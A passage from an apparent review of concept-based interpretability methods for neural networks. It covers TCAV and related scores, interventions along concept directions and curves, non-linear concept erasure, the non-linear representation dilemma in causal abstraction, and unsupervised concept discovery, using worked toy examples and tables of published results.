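Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for this with "exclusive or". Suppose each of several concepts is present half the time, independently of the others, and the network outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the output, so the completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

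Scores for single concepts can miss an effect that depends on a second concept. Suppose two concepts are each coded as 1 or −1, and the output is −h₁ × h₂. Changing either concept always reverses the answer. But the derivative with respect to h₁ is −h₂, which is positive for half of the "yes" cases and negative for the other half, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the value for no effect. Necessity and sufficiency are both 0.

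A non-linear probe doesn't help here, because each concept is already a single activation. The readout combines the concepts non-linearly. CG gives the correct value for each picture, 1 or −1, but averaging these values over the class or counting their signs hides the effect.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A concept's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the completeness, averaged over every order in which the concepts can be added. In the "exclusive or" example with two concepts, whichever is added first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each gets 0.5.

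Completeness measures whether the concepts contain enough information to get the right answers. A concept the network ignores may contain that information too, so completeness doesn't show that the network uses the concepts.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili represent combinations of concepts with a decision tree. They train a classifier for each concept, discard the concepts the layer doesn't represent well, and fit a tree that predicts the network's answer from the rest. Each path through the tree is a combination of concepts, such as "red and shaped like a zero". A tree can describe rules like "A and B, or C and D", which no weighted sum of concepts can. If the tree often disagrees with the network, the list of concepts is probably incomplete.

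A tree can also represent "exclusive or", but the usual way of growing trees may not find one that does, because it chooses one split at a time and the first split alone doesn't improve the predictions.

The method was applied to a network that graded the severity of arthritis in 16,249 knee X-rays. In the resulting tree, having a medical concept present usually led to a higher grade, which matches a general rule of thumb. As with the other scores, a concept used in the tree could simply be correlated with what the network relies on.

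### An ignored colour, scored five ways

An invented version of the coloured bars shows how the scores differ. Orientation is h₁ (1 for vertical, −1 for horizontal), colour is h₂ (1 for red, −1 for green), and the readout is l = h₁, so colour has no effect on the readout. There are two datasets, and half the bars in each are vertical. In one, colour is unrelated to orientation. In the other, 90% of vertical bars are red and 90% of horizontal bars are green.

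| Score for "red" | Question it answers | Unrelated colours | Related colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAR | What share of vertical bars lie in the region for red? | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Necessity | Are the bars that the network calls vertical red? | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency | Does the network call red bars vertical? | 0 | 0.8 |
| Completeness of colour alone | Could colour replace the activations? | 0 | 0.8 |
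| Concept gradient | How fast does the vertical score rise with redness? | 0 | 0 |

Only the concept gradient gives the right answer in both datasets, and only because q = h₂ represents colour alone. If the user trained q on data in which colour and orientation are related, q might also pick up orientation. For example, with q = h₂ + 0.5h₁, the concept gradient would be 0.4. Training q on concept sets in which colour and orientation are unrelated would reduce this risk.

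CG can also be far too small for a concept that determines the prediction. Suppose the network converts its score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−10h₁)). For a vertical bar, the probability of "vertical" is 0.99995, and CG for orientation is about 0.0005 because the probability can hardly rise further. Turning the bar to horizontal would lower the probability to 0.00005.

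## Can interventions show that a non-linear representation is used?

An intervention changes the activations by a realistic amount and reruns the rest of the network. For the vertical bar in the last example, this would reveal the large drop in probability that the concept gradient missed. If the intervention changes only the concept, any change in the output is due to the concept. Changing nothing else is difficult, especially when the concept isn't a single direction.

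### A measured step along a CAV

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, keep the linear concept but replace the derivative with a real step. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), moves the activations a distance α along the CAV and records the change in the probability of class k:

$$s_k(x) = l_k(h + \alpha v) - l_k(h)$$

Here l_k gives a probability. The shifted-baseline version of ICS makes the same comparison but removes some of the concept instead of adding more. This matters when a prediction is already almost certain, as it is for the vertical bar, because only removing some of the concept would then reveal the effect.

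To check the scores against real changes, Pfau and colleagues built two datasets in which they could alter the concept in the image itself. In microscope images of lymph nodes, they raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue and trained a network on the result. They then changed each image's contrast by 3% and measured how the prediction moved. They also put textures such as spirals and zigzags on pictures of clothes and blended one texture into another. The table shows how often each method correctly judged which of two images was more sensitive, when guessing would give 50%:

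| | RCAV | TCAV derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast in lymph nodes | 92% | 45% |
| Texture of clothes | 64% | 53% |

The 45% comes from the earliest of four layers. In the other three, TCAV got 68 to 70% and RCAV got 83 to 91%, so the gap is usually smaller than in the headline figures.

The way Pfau and colleagues scored TCAV is a likelier cause of its failure than the derivative, which they blame because it treats the readout as linear. They used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradient and therefore how strongly each image responds. Their own test of step sizes suggests that treating the readout as linear was not the problem. With α = 0.1 instead of the standard 10, RCAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly, and the average change in probability was 100 times smaller, as it would be for a linear readout.

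They also tested two combinations that should have no effect, colour on aprons and texture on great white sharks. TCAV found a significant effect in every layer, while RCAV found none after a correction for multiple tests. Much of the improvement came from using a permutation test with shuffled concept labels. For sharks, RCAV's false-positive rate before the correction was 93% with a t-test and 13% with the permutation test. These rates are correct only if the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which nobody has confirmed.

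RCAV still assumes that a concept has the same direction everywhere. Pfau and colleagues checked this by comparing the activations of each image with those of its altered copy. By their measure, the best single direction reproduced 24 to 44% of the differences for textures and 37 to 84% for contrast, depending on the layer. They think this explains why RCAV did worse on textures. But in the layer where the best direction reproduced only 37% of the differences for contrast, RCAV ordered 89% of pairs correctly, so a poor fit doesn't always make the scores inaccurate.

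### Moving between regions or along a curve

For the four animals, no fixed step can remove stripes. Here is what happens when one adds (0, −2) to every point:

| Animal | Before | After | Striped before? | Striped after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | yes | no |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | yes | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | no | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | no | yes |

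The step changes the tiger's representation to one without stripes, changes the cow's to one with stripes, and moves the zebra's and the lion's to activations that the network never produces for an animal.

One alternative is to follow the gradient of a concept function, recalculating it after every small step. With q = h₁ × h₂, following the gradient downhill from the tiger at (1, 1) leads straight to (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and there are no animals. The method works better for a tiger at (1, 0.9), whose path curves away from the diagonal and is close to the lion when q reaches −1. A tiger at (0.9, 1) ends up close to the cow.

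Even a successful move does not isolate stripes, because this layer contains no plain tigers or striped lions. Removing the tiger's stripes therefore turns it into another species. If the output then changes from "tiger" to "lion", the user can't attribute the change to stripes in particular. To isolate a concept, an intervention needs a layer in which the concept can vary while everything else stays the same.

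A straight step from a point on a curve soon leaves the curve. On a circle, the midpoint between two points 90 degrees apart is only 71% of the radius from the centre, and the midpoint between two opposite points is the centre. The readout still returns an answer there, but training did not constrain that answer to be sensible. A safer intervention replaces one position on the curve with another that real inputs produce.

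Users can check for this problem by comparing the distance from each altered activation to its nearest real ones with the usual distance between real activations. The output alone doesn't establish that the activations are normal, even if α is chosen so that the scores lie between 0.001 and 0.1, as Pfau and colleagues advise. RCAV also ordered 91% of pairs correctly with α = 100, ten times the standard step.

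### Erasing a concept

One can also try to remove a concept, rather than move it, and see whether the predictions get worse. This test works only if the erasure removes every form of the concept that the network could use.

Suppose a method tries to erase stripes by giving the striped and plain examples the same mean. In the four-animal example, both groups already average (0, 0), so the method changes nothing, and a quadratic probe that computes h₁ × h₂ still classifies every animal correctly. If the readout relied on that product, its predictions wouldn't change, and the user would wrongly conclude that the network ignores stripes.

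Setting h₂ to zero erases stripes. The tiger and the lion both move to (1, 0), and the zebra and the cow to (−1, 0). Striped and plain animals now have identical distributions, so no probe, linear or non-linear, can separate them. But the network also can no longer tell a tiger from a lion, whether or not it used stripes to do so.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase concepts non-linearly with less damage. A kernel classifier in effect draws a flat boundary in a larger space of features computed from the activations. The researchers removed one direction from that space, which they chose by training a projection to hide the concept from a classifier trained to recover it. A small neural network then converted the result back into ordinary activations.

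They applied this to gender in GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after erasure, when guessing would give about 50%:

| Kernel used to erase | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial, fixed settings | Gaussian, fixed settings | Neural network |
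|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

The erasure gives some protection against the kernel it was built for and almost none against the others. Changing the settings of a polynomial kernel is enough to recover gender. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that no single kernel captures the whole concept. Their evidence is a little narrower than that conclusion, because they removed only one direction from each feature space. Removing several might have protected better.

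The erasure only slightly reduced the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity, from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate test on biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from BERT's activations fell from 76.9% to 74.2% after erasure. This small drop doesn't show whether BERT uses gender, because the test used a new classifier trained on the erased activations instead of the rest of the original network.

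*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the problem as largely open and warns that non-linear erasure functions may harm information unrelated to the concept. Its own method learns a projection meant to make the groups' distributions match, as setting h₂ to zero does for the four animals.

If predictions don't change after an erasure, the network may still be using a form of the concept that the method missed. A large change is better evidence that the network uses what was erased, provided that erasing an equally large random part of the activations changes predictions less.

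### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) combined such an erasure with movement along a curve. They studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model's input is tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains.

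A linear probe could predict this count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance.

Gurnee and colleagues first set the activations in the curve's subspace to zero. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they erased random subspaces of the same size.

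They then edited a prompt in which the last line had 42 characters out of a maximum of about 50. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. To make the model treat the line as having c characters, they replaced one average with another:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. The intervention moves the count from one point on the curve to another and keeps whatever else is specific to the prompt. It was applied in three early layers, on the last two tokens. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model started a new line.

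The swap shows that the model uses this subspace, but it would work for any arrangement of the 150 averages there. The attention heads, which move information between tokens, provide evidence that the curve itself matters. Some heads rotate the curve for the character count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. This rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between points on the two curves from about 0.25 to almost 1. Because of the offset, such a head responds most strongly when the count is just below the width. If the model stored the count and the width each along a single direction, their product would keep growing with the count, with no natural threshold.

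A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removed the subspace of an idealised helix for the character count at layer 5. This increased errors as lines got longer but had little effect at ordinary line widths. The model may have had another way to keep count at those widths, or the idealised helix may have missed part of the real curve.

Like the weekday circle, the line-breaking curve lies in a flat subspace, so a linear map is enough to intervene on it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) distinguishes such multi-dimensional linear features from non-linear ones and reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly.

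### Can an arbitrary map match anything?

A more basic objection applies to interventions on a truly non-linear representation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map between activations and concepts can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network.

Their target is causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their tasks is to decide whether two pairs of inputs have the same status, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm might first work out whether the left pair matches. To test whether a network does this, one would:

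1. run the network on two inputs and record the activations at some layer;
2. apply an invertible function, the alignment map, which puts "the left pair matches" in some coordinates and everything else in the others;
3. replace the "left pair" coordinates of one input with those of the other;
4. apply the inverse of the map and run the rest of the network;
5. check whether the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

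Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the right output. Researchers usually restrict the alignment map to linear functions and train it to maximize this accuracy.

Without that restriction, a perfect map always exists under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
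- At every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and still have one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if one ignores rounding.

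The proof works because the activations uniquely identify the input. An arbitrary map can therefore recover the input, compute the variable from it and store the result in a coordinate reserved for that variable. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map can then send this combination to any activations that lead to the required output. The match therefore comes from the map and gives no information about how the network solves the task.

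### Untrained networks and wrong algorithms

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks. These maps reached over 80% accuracy on the matching-pairs task when applied to a small network with random weights.

They also tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. The non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network can solve the task.

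Another experiment started from a known answer. Suppose A, B and C each say whether a pair of inputs matches. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same result but use different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each formula's steps and then tested both networks for both formulas. The accuracies for the second layer were roughly:

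| Network trained to use | Formula tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | the same | 100% | 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 75% | almost 100% |
| B and (A or C) | the same | 100% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 65% | 100% |

The linear maps identified the right formula in both networks, but with the non-linear maps, the wrong formula looked about as good as the right one.

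Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. For an algorithm that copies the first input before computing the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but training didn't find it.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which worked in the experiment with the two formulas. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps also roughly followed the model's progress at the task during training, whereas the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. But this restriction assumes in advance how the network represents the concept. For example, it would have ruled out the onion code in the smallest recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively more convincing here but say they can't justify this formally. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect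 a linear representation, and otherwise see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps can also mislead, by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. With a map more flexible than a rotation, the gender of a subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for these false connections.

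Another option is to restrict where the concept may be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents a variable. It therefore requires each concept to have a particular block of coordinates, so that changing the block corresponds to changing the concept. This requirement makes the claim more specific, but it wouldn't rule out the maps of Sutter and colleagues, which already assign separate coordinates to each variable.

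### Requiring generalisation

A more promising reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues call the perfect map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the activations and the network's structure. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. In their main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but contained names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, while on the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

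This is good evidence that generalisation can separate a trained network from a random one, though it comes from one task and one size of model. Testing on new examples isn't enough by itself. The inputs in the matching-pairs task were random numbers, so the test inputs were almost certainly new, yet the maps still reached over 80% on an untrained network. A map can learn a general rule for comparing two inputs and apply it to new ones, even if the network has no such rule. Control tasks address the same problem for probes, and the equivalent here would be to train maps for wrong algorithms as well as the right one.

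An intervention's success is also harder to dismiss when its map wasn't trained on the network's outputs, because the map can't have overfit to them. The alignment maps learn from the outputs after each swap, so training directly rewards them for steering the network to the desired answer. RCAV and the line-breaking study instead define the concept from labelled inputs and examine the outputs only afterwards. The non-linear Othello intervention did the same, and it also worked on boards that can't arise in legal play.

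Such an intervention can still change the wrong thing. If a probe for cars has learned to detect roads instead, moving the activations along its gradient may add a road. A higher score for "car" would then be evidence that the network uses roads to recognize cars.

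## Can these tests discover concepts nobody has named?

CAR and concept gradients (CG) can't discover new concepts, because the user has to supply the concept to be tested. CAR needs positive and negative examples to define the concept's region, and CG needs a concept function q, which usually comes from labelled examples too. Crabbé and van der Schaar think regions could also improve concept discovery, but they leave this for future work.

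CAR can even miss part of a concept that is on the list. Suppose a user tests the four-animal layer for stripes, with zebras as the positives and lions and cows as the negatives, and forgets about tigers. With γ = 1, the density at the tiger point is:

$$\rho(1, 1) \approx 0.0003 - \frac{0.018 + 0.018}{2} \approx -0.018$$

The tiger is slightly closer to the plain animals than to the zebra, so its density is negative and it counts as plain. A kernel classifier recognises only clusters near its examples, so the user has to already know about the tigers.

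A negative result is also hard to interpret. If a probe does no better than chance, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The layer doesn't represent the concept.
- The examples are poor. The melanoma probes of Nicolson and colleagues improved when expert-labelled negatives replaced random ones.
- The probe is unsuitable. Linear probes for black and white discs did only a little better on Othello-GPT than on an untrained network, and even a neural-network probe couldn't read the onion code.

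Better examples and other probes make the last two explanations less likely but can't rule them out, because there is always another probe to try.

### Five unnamed digit concepts

CAR can still help someone interpret concepts that another method has discovered. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this with a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts while it learns to classify. The network computes its prediction as a weighted sum:

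$$f(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} \theta_s(x)\, a_s(x)$$

Here a_s(x) is the activation of concept s, and θ_s(x) is its relevance, the weight it receives for that input. The five concepts have no names. For each one, the researchers correlated its relevance across the MNIST test images with the concept density for each of their four human concepts:

| Discovered concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curve |
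|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

They matched concept 2 with vertical lines, concept 3 with horizontal lines and concept 5 with loops, and concluded that the human concepts did not cover concepts 1 and 4 well.

The matches are loose, since a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation unexplained and 0.57 leaves about two thirds. Concept 5's negative correlation with horizontal lines is stronger than its correlation with loops, so "no horizontal line" might be a better name for it. The correlations of 0.71 and −0.69 for concept 2 are one finding, because the curved digits are exactly those without a vertical line.

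Some of these correlations could be due to chance. The human concepts depend only on the digit, so if the relevance did too, each correlation would compare just ten pairs of values. Two unrelated lists of ten numbers have a correlation with an absolute value of at least 0.71 about 2% of the time, and at least 0.57 about 9% of the time. We would then expect one or two of the 20 comparisons to reach 0.57 by chance, and five do. This is only a rough guide, because the relevance probably also varies within each digit, but it suggests that the loop match is the least secure.

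For concepts 1 and 4, the comparison shows only that four particular names don't fit. To find better names, someone would have to look at the images where those concepts are most relevant.

### How discovery methods choose a shape

Discovery methods search for recurring structure in activations that have no concept labels. The kind of structure they search for largely determines the shape of the concepts they find.

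ACE, a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts photographs into segments and groups them with k-means clustering. According to Yeh and colleagues, it then treats each group as a concept set and fits a linear classifier to it. The groups replace the user's labelled examples, but the resulting concept is still an ordinary CAV with a TCAV score. *ConEx* adds that generic segments can mix several features.

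Yeh and colleagues instead search for a set of directions from which the original readout can recover the right answers, as measured by completeness. They train the directions together with a small network that rebuilds the activations from the concept scores, and maximise:

$$\log P(\text{correct label}) + \lambda_1 \cdot (\text{closeness to the nearest patches}) - \lambda_2 \cdot (\text{similarity between concepts})$$

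A patch is the part of the image that one position in the layer responds to. The fifth convolutional block of a VGG16 has 49 overlapping patches of 164 × 164 pixels. The closeness term rewards directions whose nearest patches resemble them, which should make the concepts easier for people to recognise. The last term stops the method from finding the same concept twice.

The rebuilding network is non-linear, so this method can find concepts that matter only in combination, such as the parts of an "exclusive or", but each concept is still a single direction. Yeh and colleagues also point out that a set of concepts may be highly complete yet make no sense to people, which could mean that the network bases its decisions on concepts that are hard to explain.

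Many other methods solve versions of one problem. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes them as ways of approximating a table of activations A, with one row per example, by a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx U C^\top$$

The columns of C are the concepts, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one example. The methods differ in the restrictions they place on U and C:

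| Method | Restriction | What a concept is |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each example contains exactly one concept | the centre of a cluster |
| Principal component analysis | concepts are perpendicular | a direction |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, as in CRAFT | no negative numbers | a direction that can only be added |
| Sparse autoencoder | each example contains only a few concepts | one of many directions |

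None of these methods can return "striped" as a single concept in the four-animal example. K-means minimises the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres. With two clusters, pairing the tiger with the lion and the zebra with the cow gives a total of 4, while pairing the striped animals gives 8, so k-means does not group the striped animals together. With four clusters, it puts each species in its own cluster. Principal component analysis can't single out a direction, because the points vary equally in every direction. A sparse autoencoder could give each species its own direction, which would split stripes into a tiger part and a zebra part.

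### Subspaces and curved surfaces

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) allow a concept to be a flat subspace with several dimensions. Their method expresses each activation as a combination of as few others as possible. These combinations tend to use activations from the same subspace, so the method clusters activations based on which ones appear in each other's combinations. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of each cluster.

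These subspaces divide up a prediction exactly if the readout is linear. The method splits an activation h into one part for each concept, plus a remainder, and multiplies each part by the class weights w. The results add up to the class score, apart from a constant:

$$w \cdot h = \sum_{l} w \cdot h^{(l)}$$

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff found that they needed significantly fewer concepts than more restricted methods to reach a given completeness. But each of their concepts can contain several directions, so using fewer concepts doesn't necessarily make the explanation simpler.

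They also defend linear concepts in the last hidden layer, because a linear readout can use only linear structure. This is a fair objection to looking for curved concepts there. In the four-animal layer, for example, a linear readout can't respond to h₁ × h₂, even though CAR finds the region for stripes. They consider non-linear concepts an interesting idea for earlier layers, which are followed by non-linear operations.

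In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) later dropped the linear assumption. They define a concept as a surface of any shape, represented by the cloud of activations that lie on it. Clustering by density is impractical in the 768 dimensions of their vision transformers, so they first compress the activations to at most 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then use HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters of any shape and leaves out isolated points. Each activation gets a score for how strongly it belongs to each cluster.

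They applied this to four vision transformers with the same design but different training, using a quarter of the ImageNet training set. The models trained with more supervision had less semantic structure in their activations. Their concepts also did better than linear ones in a sanity check on comparing representations.

This method can find curved groups, but each group is a single connected piece, so tigers and zebras would still be separate concepts. The result also depends on the compression, which doesn't fully preserve density, and on settings that the researchers tuned to produce well-separated clusters. They aimed to compare networks rather than to give people readable concepts.

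### Curves in pieces

Sparse autoencoders are the most common discovery method for language models, but they can return only directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how they handle concepts whose representations are curved. A curve that lies in a three-dimensional subspace needs only three directions in principle. An autoencoder could use the same three for every point on the curve, or different directions for different stretches of it.

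The researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. None represented the curved concepts compactly, since reconstructions kept improving until they used many more directions than the curve's subspace has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. For days of the week, each feature responded mainly to one day.

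The days may not be a failure. If they form seven clusters rather than a continuous ring, as Gupta and colleagues found in the same language model, one feature per day is a sensible description. The years are a better example of the problem, because someone who looked only at a feature for the last digit would not guess that it was part of a timeline.

To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active at the same time. They set s_i to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

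$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here p(s) is the probability of a particular pattern of active and inactive features, and b_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend not to be, after allowing for all the other features. Two features can belong to the same concept whether J_ij is positive or negative. For example, the features for Monday and Thursday may almost never be active on the same word, but both are part of the concept of days of the week.

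In a small comparison with three features each for colours, days and temperature, both these links and a simpler measure of how often features were active together separated the three concepts well. The similarity of the features' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not separate them.

When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a whole autoencoder without labels, it recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group of features they had not been looking for, which represented the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this as a way to generate hypotheses and say it does not recover groups reliably, because features that respond to several things make the links between features less clear.

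*From Directions to Regions* divided the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions instead of looking for directions, but this too split concepts across several regions. Emotions took up several neighbouring regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", and others a broad theme, such as film genres. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

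These figures suggest that related regions are often adjacent, though they would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for randomly chosen regions. Checking neighbours also can't link parts of a concept that are far apart, which is the case CAR was designed for.

Weighted by size, 96% of the pieces in this method's decomposition were interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. These figures come from different tests, so the exact size of the gap means little, though it is large enough that grading probably doesn't explain all of it. To assess the variation within a region, graduate students judged whether nearby activations shared a concept, while for the autoencoders a language model judged whether an existing description of each feature fitted the text.

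### More groupings than concepts

A discovery method that could join any set of clusters would return "striped" for the four animals, but it would return much else besides. There are three ways to divide the animals into two pairs, and all three have a reasonable name:

| One pair | Other pair | Possible concept |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, lion | Zebra, cow | is a cat |
| Lion, zebra | Tiger, cow | lives wild in Africa |
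| Tiger, zebra | Lion, cow | has stripes |

One flat boundary can separate the cats from the other animals, and another can separate the African animals from the rest, so a linear method could find those two concepts but would miss stripes. Allowing curved boundaries makes stripes a candidate too, but the coordinates don't show that the network uses stripes as a concept. The ten digit clusters have over a thousand possible groupings, and people have names for only a few of them.

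The same problem arises without clusters. If two activations vary independently with the same bell-shaped distribution, the points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. No method can tell from the cloud alone which two directions are meaningful. Yeh and colleagues cite a more general result by Locatello and colleagues, that a method can't learn meaningful dimensions without supervision unless it makes some further assumption.

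Each discovery method therefore relies on its own assumption. K-means relies on members of a concept lying close together, and sparse autoencoders rely on only a few concepts being present at once. Yeh and colleagues use the classifier's predictions, which at least come from the network being explained. Even under a good assumption, several sets of concepts may fit the activations. According to Bhalla and colleagues, different sets of features can describe the same curve equally well, which could explain why autoencoders often learn different features when trained from different random weights.

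### Discovering first, then testing

A discovered grouping is best treated as a candidate. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a modest version of this approach, in which a tool proposes directions without labels and people name the ones that look meaningful. Adding a test gives the following procedure:

1. Run a discovery method on unlabelled activations and collect candidates.
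2. Show people examples in which each candidate is strong and others in which it is weak, and ask for a name.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the activations gather new examples with and without the named property.
4. Test the named concept like any other predefined one, with the same controls and interventions.

The third step is necessary because a cluster's own members can't confirm its name. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) groups a language model's vocabulary without labels, builds a detector from half of each group's members, and tests whether the detector can tell the other half from random words. Success shows that the members are similar, but the clustering had already selected them for similarity. Someone who named a group "animals" could check that name only by testing the detector on animal words from outside the group.

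Suppose someone looks at the digit images in which concept 4 of the self-explaining network is most relevant and suggests the name "slanted". They could collect slanted and upright versions of all ten digits, so that a probe can't rely on the digit's identity. They could then train the probe on some writers and test it on others. If the probe fails, the name may be wrong even though the candidate concept is real, and they could try another name. After many attempts, one name may pass by luck, so the final choice needs to be tested again on new examples.

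*ConEx* automates much of the procedure for images, but begins with names. It uses vision-language models to suggest attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and to outline them in the photographs. It keeps an attribute if it appears in enough of the class's images and if the attributes together cover enough of the object. It then builds a CAV from the outlined segments and measures how much the predicted probability falls when it sets the pixels associated with the concept to zero:

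$$\frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without the concept})}{p(x)}$$

This saves the user from writing the list and collecting the examples. However, the candidates come from what other models associate with the class, not from the activations of the network under test, so a feature that nobody would think to mention stays undiscovered. The drop in probability is also imperfect evidence of influence, because filling segments with zeros creates artefacts at the edges that could affect the prediction. *ConEx* avoids zero-filling for this reason when it builds the CAVs of convolutional networks.

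*From Directions to Regions* starts from the activations instead. It found regions without labels, then used labelled examples to select the parts that represented a known variable, such as the continent of a place, and checked the selection with interventions. The accuracy for continents in Llama 3.1 was 81.6%, compared with 70.6% for sparse autoencoders and 81.1% for a fully supervised method. For a variable for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, it was only 70.5%, compared with 91.7% for the supervised method. Unlabelled discovery can therefore find structure that a network uses for some known variables. The benchmark supplied the variables' names, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can name a new region correctly.

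CAR could be useful for testing candidate concepts whose examples form separate clusters. If a discovery method returns one cluster of tigers and another of zebras, a person might suggest that both belong to "striped", and CAR can represent the two as one concept. High accuracy alone wouldn't confirm this, because a kernel classifier can join any two clusters. Supporting the name would also take evidence that the network treats the two clusters alike, for instance that a change which removes stripes from tigers has a similar effect on its predictions for zebras.
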